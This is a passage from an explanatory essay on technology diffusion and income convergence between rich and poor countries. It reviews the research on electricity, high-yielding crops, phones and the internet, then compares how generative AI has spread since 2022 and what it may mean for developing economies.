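If the poorest country's income was exactly $250 in 1870, the richest country's was 8.7 times as high. The ratio rose to 38.5 in 1960 and 45.2 in 1990. The $250 assumption is cautious, because a higher income in the poorest country would mean a smaller gap in 1870 and even greater divergence afterwards. These ratios compare only the two extremes, but Pritchett also estimated that average income in 17 rich countries rose from 2.4 times the average elsewhere in 1870 to 4.2 times in 1960 and 4.5 times in 1990, so most of the divergence came before 1960.

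The pattern has since changed. *Converging to Convergence*, by Kremer, Willis and You, compares countries' incomes with their growth over the following ten years. Its estimates imply that a country with a tenth of another's income grew, on average, about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the richer country between 1985 and 1995, but about 1.6 points a year faster between 2005 and 2015.

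Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, also found that poorer countries had been catching up since the mid-1990s. American income per person was nearly 30 times India's in 1990 and nine times in 2017. The share of low-income countries with negative average growth also fell, from 42 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 2010s. But at the average pace of 2000 to 2019, a typical developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its current income and the level it is heading towards.

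Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Comment on "Converging to Convergence"*, found no major change in the pattern of convergence. In an earlier version, *Converging to Converge?*, they attribute the apparent change to a failure to allow for lasting differences between countries. Their method treats each country as moving towards its own normal level of income, which may be permanently low. Kremer, Willis and You reply that this removes the differences they want to study. The simpler comparison, which makes no such allowance, seems right for judging whether poor countries have been catching up with rich ones. Acemoglu and Molina's objection matters more for what caused the change and whether it will last.

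Whether poorer countries appear to be catching up also depends on the starting date. The Center for Global Development concedes that they have not grown faster than richer ones on average since 1960. This is compatible with recent convergence, because a comparison that starts in 1960 combines decades of divergence with the later catch-up.

Convergence between countries also doesn't guarantee that the poorest people gain. *Growing Pains?*, another comment on the same research, points out that inequality within countries was rising at the same time.

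It is less clear whether convergence has stalled since the pandemic, because Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian's data end in 2019. China has continued to gain on the United States since 2021, but that doesn't show whether poorer countries in general are still catching up.

### Whether phones and the internet explain the timing

Comin and Mestieri's simulation does not predict this change. In their model, countries outside the West still grow more slowly than Western ones in 2000, and growth rates become roughly equal only around 2100. One possible reason for the mismatch is that poor countries began using new technologies more heavily after the data were collected, as they did with mobile phones.

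However, mobile phones and the internet arrived too late to have started the change. The trend towards convergence began around 1990, and by the late 1990s poorer countries were growing faster than richer ones, although hardly anyone in the least developed countries had a mobile phone or internet access. These technologies could at most have strengthened the trend in the 2000s.

If faster-spreading technology were the main cause, countries with similar policies, schooling and institutions should also have begun to converge more quickly. *Converging to Convergence* reports no obvious speed-up among them. This test is limited because better policies may themselves have helped technology spread. For example, a government that opened its telecoms market to competition would have changed both its policies and the spread of technology.

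Policies and institutions became more alike. Of 20 measures that Kremer, Willis and You could compare over time, 17 converged between 1985 and 2015, mostly towards the levels typical of richer countries. The timing fits better than that of phones, but the link to growth is uncertain. In 1985 a markedly better score for political rights predicted growth about 0.6 percentage points higher over the next decade, but for 2005 to 2015 it predicted almost no difference. Avoiding very bad policies may have been enough, or the earlier link may never have been causal.

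Commodity prices may have strengthened convergence without starting it. An opinion column in Asharq Al-Awsat links the catch-up of the 2000s to rising prices for natural resources and to China's faster growth after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. But the trend towards convergence began about a decade before the price boom, and it remains when Kremer, Willis and You leave out resource-rich countries.

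China's own growth can't explain the result, because both studies count each country equally, whatever its population. Weighting countries by population would give China and India far more influence. China also affected other countries by buying their raw materials and competing with their factories, and neither study separates out those effects. But when Patel and colleagues left out Asian countries, they found significantly slower convergence.

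An explanation based on phones is hard to reconcile with sub-Saharan Africa's experience. Mobile phones spread quickly there in the 2000s, yet convergence is stronger in both studies without the region. Phones may have raised growth in African economies, but not enough for the region to keep up with other poor countries.

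## What predicted catching up or falling behind

Economists have tried to explain why some poor countries caught up after a new technology arrived while others fell further behind. Their explanations include schooling, roads and power supplies, the cost of getting started, resistance from established businesses, and the tools a country's ancestors used in 1500. Several clearly mattered for at least one technology, but none has strong evidence for all four of electricity, high-yielding crops, mobile phones and the internet.

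### A model that allows both outcomes

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that education matters largely because it helps a country adopt other people's inventions. In their model, a country's technology grows each year by

g + c × (T/A − 1)

where A is the level of its technology, T is the leader's level, g is the growth it achieves through its own inventions, and c is how readily it absorbs technology from abroad. Both g and c rise with schooling. The further a country falls behind, the larger T/A becomes and the faster the country grows. It always ends up growing as fast as the leader, though at a lower level.

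Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, considered a less hopeful version, which the *Handbook of Economic Growth* published in 2005:

g + c × (1 − A/T)

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the country can never grow faster than g + c. If the leader grows faster than that, the country falls behind forever. Benhabib and Spiegel include this limit because very advanced technology may be hard for a country far behind to adopt, for instance because its designers assumed that workers have plenty of other equipment.

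Suppose the leader's technology grows by 2 percent a year and the follower's g is 0.5 percent. The table gives the follower's eventual level as a share of the leader's:

| | c = 2% | c = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Phelps | 57% | 40% |
| Benhabib and Spiegel | 25% | falls towards zero |

If c is 2 percent, the follower in Benhabib and Spiegel's model settles at a quarter of the leader's level, where its growth rate, 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 2 percent, matches the leader's. If c is 1 percent, the follower can't grow faster than 1.5 percent, and its level relative to the leader's eventually halves about every 140 years. Catching up here means only matching the leader's growth rate, which a country can do while remaining much poorer.

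### Schooling

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries, using productivity growth from 1960 to 1995 and the average years of schooling of people over 25. They estimated a number that should be near 1 if their own version was right and near −1 if Nelson and Phelps's was. The main estimate was 2.3, too imprecise to distinguish from 1 but probably above zero. When they used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, they could no longer rule out zero. The results therefore favour their version, in which countries can fall behind for ever, but not conclusively.

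From these estimates, Benhabib and Spiegel calculated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They had used growth over those same 35 years to calculate the threshold, so this result is not a forecast, and they say themselves that it is not a formal test. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

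Countries with little schooling in 1960 also tended to have other disadvantages. When Benhabib and Spiegel allowed for tropical climate, access to the sea, life expectancy, trade policy and other differences, schooling was still linked to catching up. But its separate effect on growth was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less precise.

More schooling alone was not enough for a country to catch up. Togo and the Central African Republic both raised average schooling more than fivefold between 1960 and 1995, yet their productivity fell. Years of schooling are also a poor measure of what pupils learned. Engineers and literate factory workers seem to have helped the United States, Norway and India, but this evidence comes from case histories, and India's call centres show that technology can also raise schooling.

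### Technical books in Japanese

Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that modern industry failed to spread to most of the non-Western world in the nineteenth century partly because even educated people there had few technical books in languages they could read. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of the books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

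Japan began in much the same position. One early cotton-mill project waited a year while a translator put an English book on spinning into Dutch, which the project's Japanese adviser could read. Japanese had no words for much of the new machinery, and translators needed to agree on a shared set of terms. The government produced English–Japanese dictionaries, including a small one in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew. "Telegraph", for example, became "electric message".

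The government also paid for translations. Private publishers had little reason to do so, because a rival could paraphrase a translated book and sell its own version. Of the technical translators from 1870 to 1885 whom Juhász and colleagues could identify, 74 percent were government employees. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60 percent by the end of the century.

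Japan was changing in many other ways at the time, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. They measured how closely the wording of English technical manuals for each industry matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals matched the patents much more closely than charcoal manuals did, so textile firms stood to gain more from reading about British inventions. They then tracked each industry's exports from 1880 to 1910 in 37 countries and regions.

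In Japan, industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had exports that grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity that grew 1.2 points a year faster. This pattern appeared only after Japanese readers had the books. It was weaker in regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, and on average it did not appear elsewhere.

Comparing industries rules out anything that helped all Japanese industries equally, such as a sound currency, but it can't so easily rule out help that went to the same industries as the books. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, mostly English speakers, and founded an engineering college that taught from British manuals. Most of the hiring came well before exports took off, which favours the books as the explanation, but newly trained engineers would also have needed some years to make a difference.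 The study is strong evidence that technical knowledge mattered, and somewhat weaker evidence that people had to get it from books in their own language.

### What a technology asks of its users

Complementary inputs mattered most clearly for the new wheat and rice varieties, which did best with fertiliser and irrigation, and for electricity, which created more jobs in Indian villages that had a booming crop to process. Mobile phone users needed fewer such inputs.

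The smallest sum a user must spend may also affect how fast a technology spreads. In the Kenyan experiment, having to find the money within weeks deterred many households from getting an electricity connection. Prepaid airtime let phone users spend very little at a time, and farmers could try new seed on part of a field. Small payments are a plausible reason why phones spread faster than electricity, but this is hard to test. A phone also costs less in total than a connection, so a simple comparison can't show whether the lower price or the smaller payments made the difference.

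A technology's fit with local conditions mattered most for crops, as African farmers' long wait for suitable varieties showed. In 1998, the economists Susanto Basu and David Weil extended the idea to industry, arguing that methods designed for countries with a lot of machinery per worker may be of little use in countries with much less. That could explain why some countries fail to catch up, but it doesn't fit the cotton mills of 1910 well. Japanese looms produced nearly as much as English ones, although Japan was far poorer.

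### Resistance from people who profit from the old technology

Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott argued in 1994 that firms face higher barriers to adopting better technology in some countries than in others, and that these differences could explain large income gaps between countries. They modeled these barriers but did not measure them directly.

*Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) tests indirectly for one kind of barrier, lobbying by established producers. If a new technology is vastly better, people will adopt it whatever the old producers do. Lobbying is worthwhile when the new technology is only somewhat better, and when a few large producers own the old one and have profits to protect. Corrupt courts and unelected governments should therefore slow the spread of trucks, which competed with railways, more than the spread of personal computers, which had no close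 rival.

Comin and Hobijn tested this on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. Compared with technologies that had no close rival, those with one did spread faster under democratic governments and effective courts, and more slowly under military rule. The test is clever because most other benefits of good government should help both kinds of technology. But Comin and Hobijn had to judge which technologies were close rivals, and their measure of court quality covers only the early 1980s, long after many of the technologies had spread.

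China's railways show how resistance could slow the spread of a technology. In the late nineteenth century, boat owners and officials who profited from carrying tax rice by canal opposed the railways. Opponents blew up bridges, and builders could not get permits for the best routes, or sometimes for any route. By the end of the century China had 829 kilometres of railway, while Portugal, about a hundredth of its size, had almost three times as much. Portugal's government was no more democratic than China's for most of this period, but according to Comin and Hobijn it had no navigable rivers and so no canal interests to protect. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only an illustration.

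The study's sample contains no poor countries, and its result may not hold there, judging by the spread of mobile phones. Comin and Hobijn class the mobile phone as a modest improvement on the landline, and landlines had a few large owners. According to the theory, landline monopolies should therefore have fought hard against mobile phones. Most governments in poor countries still licensed private mobile operators, perhaps because they had so few landlines to protect and the licences brought in money. Ethiopia, which kept a state monopoly for a long time, fits the theory better.

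### Technology in 1500

*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) compares technology in 1500 with income per person in 2002 for more than 100 present-day countries. It gives each country a technology score from 0 to 1, based on which of 24 technologies people there had, such as ploughs, paper, steel, muskets and ocean-going ships.

The score explained 18 percent of the variation in income. The United States, Canada and Australia did not fit the pattern, since they had low scores in 1500 and are now rich. European settlers had largely replaced the original inhabitants there, so Comin and colleagues recalculated each country's score based on where the ancestors of its present population came from. The new score explained 50 percent of the variation. Their estimate implies that a country with a score of 1 would be 26 times as rich as a country with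 a score of 0, or between 6 and 13 times as rich after allowing for geography.

Old technology may make new technology easier to adopt, as when metalworking skills helped printers make type. But the same places may also have had some lasting advantage that encouraged technology in every century. Comin and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They did find that technology persisted even when they compared sectors within the same country, which removes the influence of anything that affects all of a country's sectors equally.

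Neighbouring countries also resemble each other in history and income, so a sample of 100 countries provides fewer than 100 independent observations. Conley and Kelly (2025), in *The standard errors of persistence*, warn that for this reason the findings of many studies linking the distant past to the present may be less certain than reported. In this case, much of the link comes from differences between continents, and allowing for those reduced the estimate by about a third.

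Countries' relative positions could also change a lot. In 1500 China scored 0.88 and Western Europe 0.94, yet by the late twentieth century China used modern technologies far less than Western Europe did. Comin and colleagues think their results are more useful for explaining today's differences than for predicting future ones.

### The four technologies compared

In the table below, "strong" means a direct test or a well-understood physical cause shows that the factor affected who adopted the technology or gained from it. "Weak" means the evidence consists of correlations, surveys or case histories. "None" means the research covered so far offers no real evidence, though the factor may still have mattered.

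| Predictor | Electricity | High-yielding crops | Mobile phones | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling and technical skills | weak | weak | none | weak |
| Complementary inputs | strong | strong | weak | weak |
| Smallest sum a user must spend | strong | none | weak | weak |
| Competition and incumbents' resistance | none | none | weak | weak |
| Fit with local conditions | none | strong | weak | weak |
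| Technical knowledge in the local language | none | none | none | none |
| Technology history | weak | none | weak | weak |

Only four of the 28 cells contain strong evidence. The row for technical knowledge is empty because the Japanese study covers older inventions, such as spinning machines and steam engines. The evidence on technology history is weak because Comin and colleagues combined electricity, mobile phones and the internet with seven other technologies in a single measure.

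Mobile phones have no strong cells, partly because they spread almost everywhere, which leaves few failures to compare with the successes.

Four technologies are too few to show how much weight each of the seven predictors deserves, and several combinations would fit the record equally well. The predictors also tend to occur together. A country with good schools is more likely to have reliable power, honest courts and cheap credit. Japan's government, for example, supplied books, schools and foreign instructors within the same few decades.

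Income is another complication because rich countries can pay for more schooling, irrigation and research, so a factor can look like a cause of catching up when it is partly a result. Comin and Mestieri (2010) raise this problem for their measure of use in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, and it applies to most of the predictors too.

### What governments changed within a decade or two

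Competition changed fastest, since a government could license a second or third mobile operator within a few years. The amount a user had to spend at once could also fall quickly, though with phones this was largely due to companies selling prepaid airtime.

Expanding schooling and building up a stock of technical books took closer to two decades. Japan went from very few technical books to one of the world's largest collections between about 1870 and 1890. Between 1874 and 1890, the share of Japanese boys in elementary school rose from 40 to 91 percent, and the share of girls from 15 to 72 percent. The education of the whole workforce changes more slowly, because most workers left school long ago.

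Crop research also took time, well over a decade in Africa. Other inputs, such as fertiliser in Africa and reliable power, improved even more slowly. No policy could change a country's climate, its distance from the sea or the tools its people's ancestors had in 1500.

Even the quicker changes needed money. Japan introduced a new land tax in 1873, and by 1884 it collected about eight times as much tax per person as China. The Japanese government spent 11 percent of its budget on education in 1880. China would have needed nearly nine-tenths of its tax revenue to spend as much per person.

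## AI since 2022: how the pattern compares

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the middle of 2026, nearly one in five working-age people worldwide were using generative AI, programs that produce text, images or computer code on request. It reached poorer countries far sooner than electricity or the internet did, though people there use it less and few of the companies that sell it are based there. AI can do some of the office work that India and the Philippines export. It can also give advice in places with few doctors or teachers.

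### Why the short delay is hard to compare with earlier ones

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that AI is spreading faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. By its figures, rich countries began using steam engines about 80 years before lower-income countries used them widely. The delay was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. At ChatGPT's launch, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

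The delays of 80, 40 and 20 years run from first use in rich countries to wide use in poorer ones. The World Bank cites research by Comin and Mestieri for these figures, but they measured the time from a technology's invention to its first arrival in a country, and found average lags of 47 years for electricity and 6 for the internet. A third method compares the dates at which two groups of countries reached the same level of use. By that measure, the least developed countries were nearly 25 years behind on the internet.

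The ChatGPT figure describes how traffic was divided between countries, not how many people in each used the chatbot, so it doesn't measure a lag. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, and high-income countries have about a sixth. If each group produced roughly half the traffic, a person in a high-income country produced, on average, four to five times as much as a person in a middle-income one.

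Low-income countries account for very little of this traffic. The table gives the World Bank's estimates of ChatGPT use among internet users in April 2025. The last column multiplies these estimates by the share of each group's population that was online in 2024.

| Country group | Share of internet users (%) | Approximate share of all people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | nearly 25 | 23 |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8 | 4.7 |
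| Lower-middle-income | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Low-income | 0.7 | 0.2 |

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by early 2023, so high-income countries must have passed 0.2 percent within weeks of the launch. Low-income countries were more than two years behind even at this low level of use. That delay is much shorter than the ten or eleven years for mobile phones, but the phone delay was measured at five subscriptions per 100 people, and low-income countries were still far below five ChatGPT users per 100.

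ChatGPT also reached people through phones, cables and towers that companies had spent decades building, which is a large part of why it spread so quickly. People without access to those networks could not use it.

### Use by country up to mid-2026

The broadest estimates come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, and divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The second-quarter 2026 figures come from a later edition, which the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported on in September.

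| Period | North (%) | South (%) | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Measured in percentage points, AI use grew more than twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in early 2026, and Microsoft describes the gap as widening. Relative to each group's starting level, use grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South, and in the next quarter it grew slightly faster in the South. The ratio of use in the North to use in the South has hardly changed in a year. For people who still don't use AI, the gap in percentage points matters more, and it has grown in every period.

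A ratio below 2 is small compared with the one for mobile phones, where high-income countries once had about 460 times as many subscriptions per person as low-income ones. But the Global South includes China, Brazil and other middle-income countries, so its average is a poor guide to AI use in the poorest countries. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widened sharply where GDP per person was below $20,000, and that in some of the least developed countries fewer than 10 percent of working-age people used AI.

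The United States, the inventor's home country, doesn't lead either. In the first quarter of 2026 it ranked 21st, at 31.3 percent, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 percent and Singapore at 63.4 percent. Thailand, a middle-income country with good phone networks, was at only 12.4 percent.

Language may explain some of these differences. Even after allowing for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written material online. In South Korea, use rose from about 26 percent in the first half of 2025 to 37 percent in early 2026, after OpenAI released a model that was much better at Korean. This resembles Japan's experience with technical books in the nineteenth century. But the new models had also improved at many other things, so better Korean may not explain the whole rise.

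Microsoft estimates AI use in whole countries from anonymous data on its own products, adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who uses one all day, so these estimates are closer to a measure of how many people have used AI than of how much they use it.

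Microsoft's figures give a rough idea of how much internet access matters. They show that 90.1 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives 30.5 percent in the North and 23.4 percent in the South, which lowers the ratio between them from 1.79 to 1.30. Internet access would then account for about half of the gap. However, part of this result comes from Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to calculate the number of AI users.

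### Heavy users and light users

Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported in its *Economic Index* in September 2025 that use of Claude per working-age person tended to be 0.7 percent higher in a country with 1 percent more GDP per person. On that pattern, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use (0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2), which is twice as much relative to income. Comin and Mestieri also measured use relative to income, so by their standard this would not look like a gap in intensity.

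A single worldwide figure can hide differences in how AI use varies with income, though. In the World Bank's ChatGPT estimates, the two middle-income groups are close together, although one is several times richer than the other. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, which probably lowers the figure for the upper group. Low-income countries fit the pattern even less well. High-income countries are roughly 60 times as rich per person as low-income ones at market exchange rates, which under Anthropic's pattern would mean an 18-fold difference in use. The actual difference in ChatGPT use was more than 100-fold. Income seems to matter most where people are too poor to have a smartphone or an internet connection.

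The World Bank found that in 2025 people used chatbots more intensively in countries with faster internet, better access to electricity, more schooling and more effective governments, even after allowing for income. The same conditions predicted the use of earlier technologies, and they are just as hard to separate from one another in the case of AI.

The gap in AI use between poorer countries and the leading ones is smaller among businesses than among the general population. In World Bank surveys from 2026, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the surveys covered only formal firms with at least five workers, so they missed most self-employed people, who make up more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

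Not every user gains, either. In an experiment in Kenya, small business owners got an AI assistant on WhatsApp that advised them on stock, customers and marketing. It helped only the owners who were already doing well, apparently because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. In China, too, the largest benefits went to firms that were already highly productive, in regions with good digital networks and banks. If this pattern holds generally, a country's average use will overstate how widely the gains have spread within it.

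### Where the chips, models and money are

At the end of 2025 the World Bank listed 17 leading publicly traded AI companies. Eleven are headquartered in the United States, two in China, two in South Korea, and one each in Taiwan and the Netherlands. The best-known developers outside that list are also American (OpenAI and Anthropic) or Chinese (ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI).

Most newcomers cannot afford to invest in AI on the scale of the leading companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were expected to invest a combined total of about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. American companies received $285 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than 20 times as much as Chinese companies, which came second. This comparison excludes state funding, which matters more in China.

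Much of this investment becomes income for the companies that supply the data centres, such as the American chip designer Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC, and the South Korean memory producers SK Hynix and Samsung, which have earned large early profits. How much profit the model developers will keep depends on competition, which has been fierce among cheaper models. In late 2022, the model behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers price their models. Two years later, a model of similar ability cost $0.07. This price drop of more than 99 percent benefits users, much as Nordhaus would have predicted, though the newest models cost far more than $0.07.

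Developing countries supply about half of world exports of the goods used to build AI systems, with China first, followed by Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. These goods' share of world trade rose from about 13 percent in 2023 to nearly 17 percent at the end of 2025. As with the iPhone, the value of these exports overstates what the assembling countries earn. Malaysia may be starting to move beyond assembly, half a century after the first foreign chip factories opened there. In 2025 a Malaysian company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first locally designed advanced chip.

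Hardly any of this reaches low-income countries. They export some of the minerals used in chips and batteries, and higher demand should raise the prices of those minerals, but they have almost no part in making models or hardware.

### What the forecasts assume

In the main forecasts, richer countries gain more from AI. *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti and colleagues, IMF, 2025) uses a model of the world economy in which countries differ in how much of their work AI can affect, how well prepared they are (in skills, digital networks and regulation), and whether they can get the necessary data and technology. The estimates imply that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow this gap but not close it.

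The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence, most of it from Asia and the Pacific. It warns that AI could reverse decades of narrowing gaps between countries, because they start with very different levels of skill, computing power and government capacity. The title recalls the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest.

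The World Bank is much more hopeful in tone, saying that AI "can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century", but its numbers are close to the IMF's. If countries keep their present mix of jobs and adoption rates, the Bank expects productivity gains in advanced economies to be more than double those in developing ones. Wider adoption in rich countries accounts for about two-thirds of the difference.

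Its most optimistic growth scenario for the 2020s is the most revealing:

| Potential growth (percent a year) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Developing countries | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Developing countries' lead | 2.9 | 1.3 |

All countries grow faster, but the poorer countries' lead in growth shrinks by more than half. These rates are for total output, and population grows roughly 0.8 percentage points a year faster in developing countries, so their lead in growth per person would fall from about 2.1 points to about 0.5. Over ten years, a 2.1-point lead would raise income per person in developing countries by 23 percent relative to advanced economies, while a 0.5-point lead would raise it by 5 percent. The convergence that began around 2000 would nearly stop, even though poor countries would be growing faster than they otherwise would have.

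All these estimates depend heavily on which jobs AI can affect. The World Bank considers 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries suitable for automation by generative AI, compared with 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income ones, where more people farm, build and trade. If AI made office and professional work 20 percent more productive, output would rise by 6 percent in a rich economy where such work makes up 30 percent of output, and by 2 percent in a poor one where it makes up 10 percent.

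This arithmetic works well for a technology that helps people do their existing jobs, but badly if AI does things that nobody in the country was doing. A district with no doctor has no medical tasks for AI to speed up, so the method counts almost no benefit from medical advice there, although the benefit might be large. The World Bank's case for optimism rests mainly on such new tasks, but it acknowledges that its exposure figures leave them out, so its growth figures do too.

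The forecasts could also be wrong in the other direction. They are more or less based on today's AI, but a system that could run robots cheaply would affect farms, factories and building sites, where most people in poor countries work.

### Competing with the labour that poor countries sell

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, describe how AI could leave some developing countries worse off. For half a century, many of them have grown by exporting cheap labour, either directly or in the form of clothes and electronics. If machines can do the same work, demand for that labour falls, as does the price of these countries' exports. AI may also reduce the need for raw materials, which would hurt mineral exporters. Because a few companies with the best systems can serve the whole world, much of the gain may go to their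 owners as monopoly profit.

This is the terms-of-trade loss that Samuelson described, except that the improvement is happening in rich countries instead of China. The same thing happened in the early nineteenth century, when British spinning and weaving machines took away the export markets of India's hand spinners and weavers, who had been among the world's leading suppliers of cotton cloth. Electricity, phones and the internet mostly had the opposite effect, making it easier for workers in poor countries to sell their labour.

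The prediction about raw materials has not come true so far, because data centres need large amounts of copper and electricity. The prediction about labour is easier to test now than in 2021, at least for work that people do on a computer.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a success rate of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

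A client doesn't know beforehand which attempts will succeed, so that does not mean AI can replace 41 percent of freelancers. But a client can try the AI first and hire a freelancer only if it fails. Suppose the attempt costs $20, checking the result costs another $20, and the AI succeeds 41.3 percent of the time.

| Average cost to the client ($) | $200 project | $50 project |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a freelancer | 200 | 50 |
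| Try AI first, then hire a freelancer if needed | 157 | 69 |

On the larger project, the client saves 21 percent, while freelancers lose 41 percent of their sales. On the $50 project, hiring a person straight away is still cheaper. Low wages therefore protect workers for a while, but less so as AI gets cheaper and more reliable. If checking costs nothing and the AI attempt costs $5, clients will try AI first on the $50 project too.

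Actual losses are harder to find. The World Bank cites research on one large freelance platform, where jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, though some clients may have moved to other platforms. The biggest drops were in work that AI does easily. Another study suggests that AI increases outsourcing by making the workers more productive, and a third finds no measurable effect. After generative AI arrived, employers in China and India advertised fewer of the office jobs most exposed to it, especially for beginners. The World Bank reports that ChatGPT has displaced far fewer jobs in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones.

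Most of this evidence is about weaker AI than companies can buy now, so the early studies don't show what happens when an agent's success rate has risen sixteenfold in about a year. Freelance projects also differ from the long contracts that make up most of India's and the Philippines' service exports. A bank that outsources its customer service wants a supplier that will answer for mistakes and follow its rules, which may slow the change.

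The losses would fall mainly on middle-income countries such as India and the Philippines. Outsourcing revenue is about 8 percent of output in the Philippines. Low-income countries export hardly any outsourced services, so they have little to lose directly, but they could lose a route to growth that India had. Their firms that need translation, design or bookkeeping would gain from lower prices, wherever the supplier is.

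### Supplying expertise that is scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with 16.7 worldwide. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with 15 in high-income countries. Training more professionals takes decades, and many of them emigrate. If AI can do part of their work, or let a nurse do part of a doctor's, the countries with the fewest experts stand to gain the most. No earlier general-purpose technology offered such a direct way to make up for a shortage of experts, though a phone could already connect a patient to a distant doctor.

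The World Bank has collected encouraging results from some trials. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, an AI maths tutor that works by text message on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week. After eight months they had gained almost an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot learned more and sought care more often. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received AI weather forecasts changed how much they spent on their crops, and some saved up to $560.

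These projects are small and usually get close support from the people who designed them. The Telangana result comes from AI that predicts the weather, not from a chatbot. Fewer than 0.2 percent of published articles on AI in health care measure its effect on the quality or efficiency of care in poor settings. The World Bank says it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI is speeding up growth or improving services on a large scale.

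Some AI systems have worked poorly in new places, as the first crop varieties imported into Africa did. A British system for assessing patients with suspected COVID-19 was much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A system that screens for eye damage from diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken by nurses because the clinics were too dimly lit. For this reason, the World Bank thinks most countries should concentrate on adapting existing AI to local languages and conditions, and let the few that can afford it build the most advanced models.

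Adapting an AI model is quicker than breeding a crop, which took well over a decade in Africa, but the shortages that limit its use cannot be fixed as quickly. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, and 89 percent of the region's ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. Voice calls get around some of these problems, but a correct diagnosis has limited use in a clinic without medicine. Expert advice helps most in places that have the nurses, drugs, fertiliser or credit to act on it, and these are seldom the poorest places.

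### Access that owners can withdraw

The owner of an AI model that runs on servers in Virginia can raise the price, change the terms or switch it off, and a foreign government cannot take the model over. Mexico, by contrast, could take over foreign-owned power stations because they stood on Mexican soil, and a farmer who got seed from a public breeding centre could replant it every year without anyone's permission.

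Companies and governments have already restricted technology in this way. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before most of it took effect, but kept strict controls on sales to China.

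Safety can also be a reason to limit access to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, because criminals could have used it to break into computer systems. The same ability helps defenders, and poor countries are badly placed to manage without it. Only six low-income countries have a computer emergency team in the main international association of such teams.

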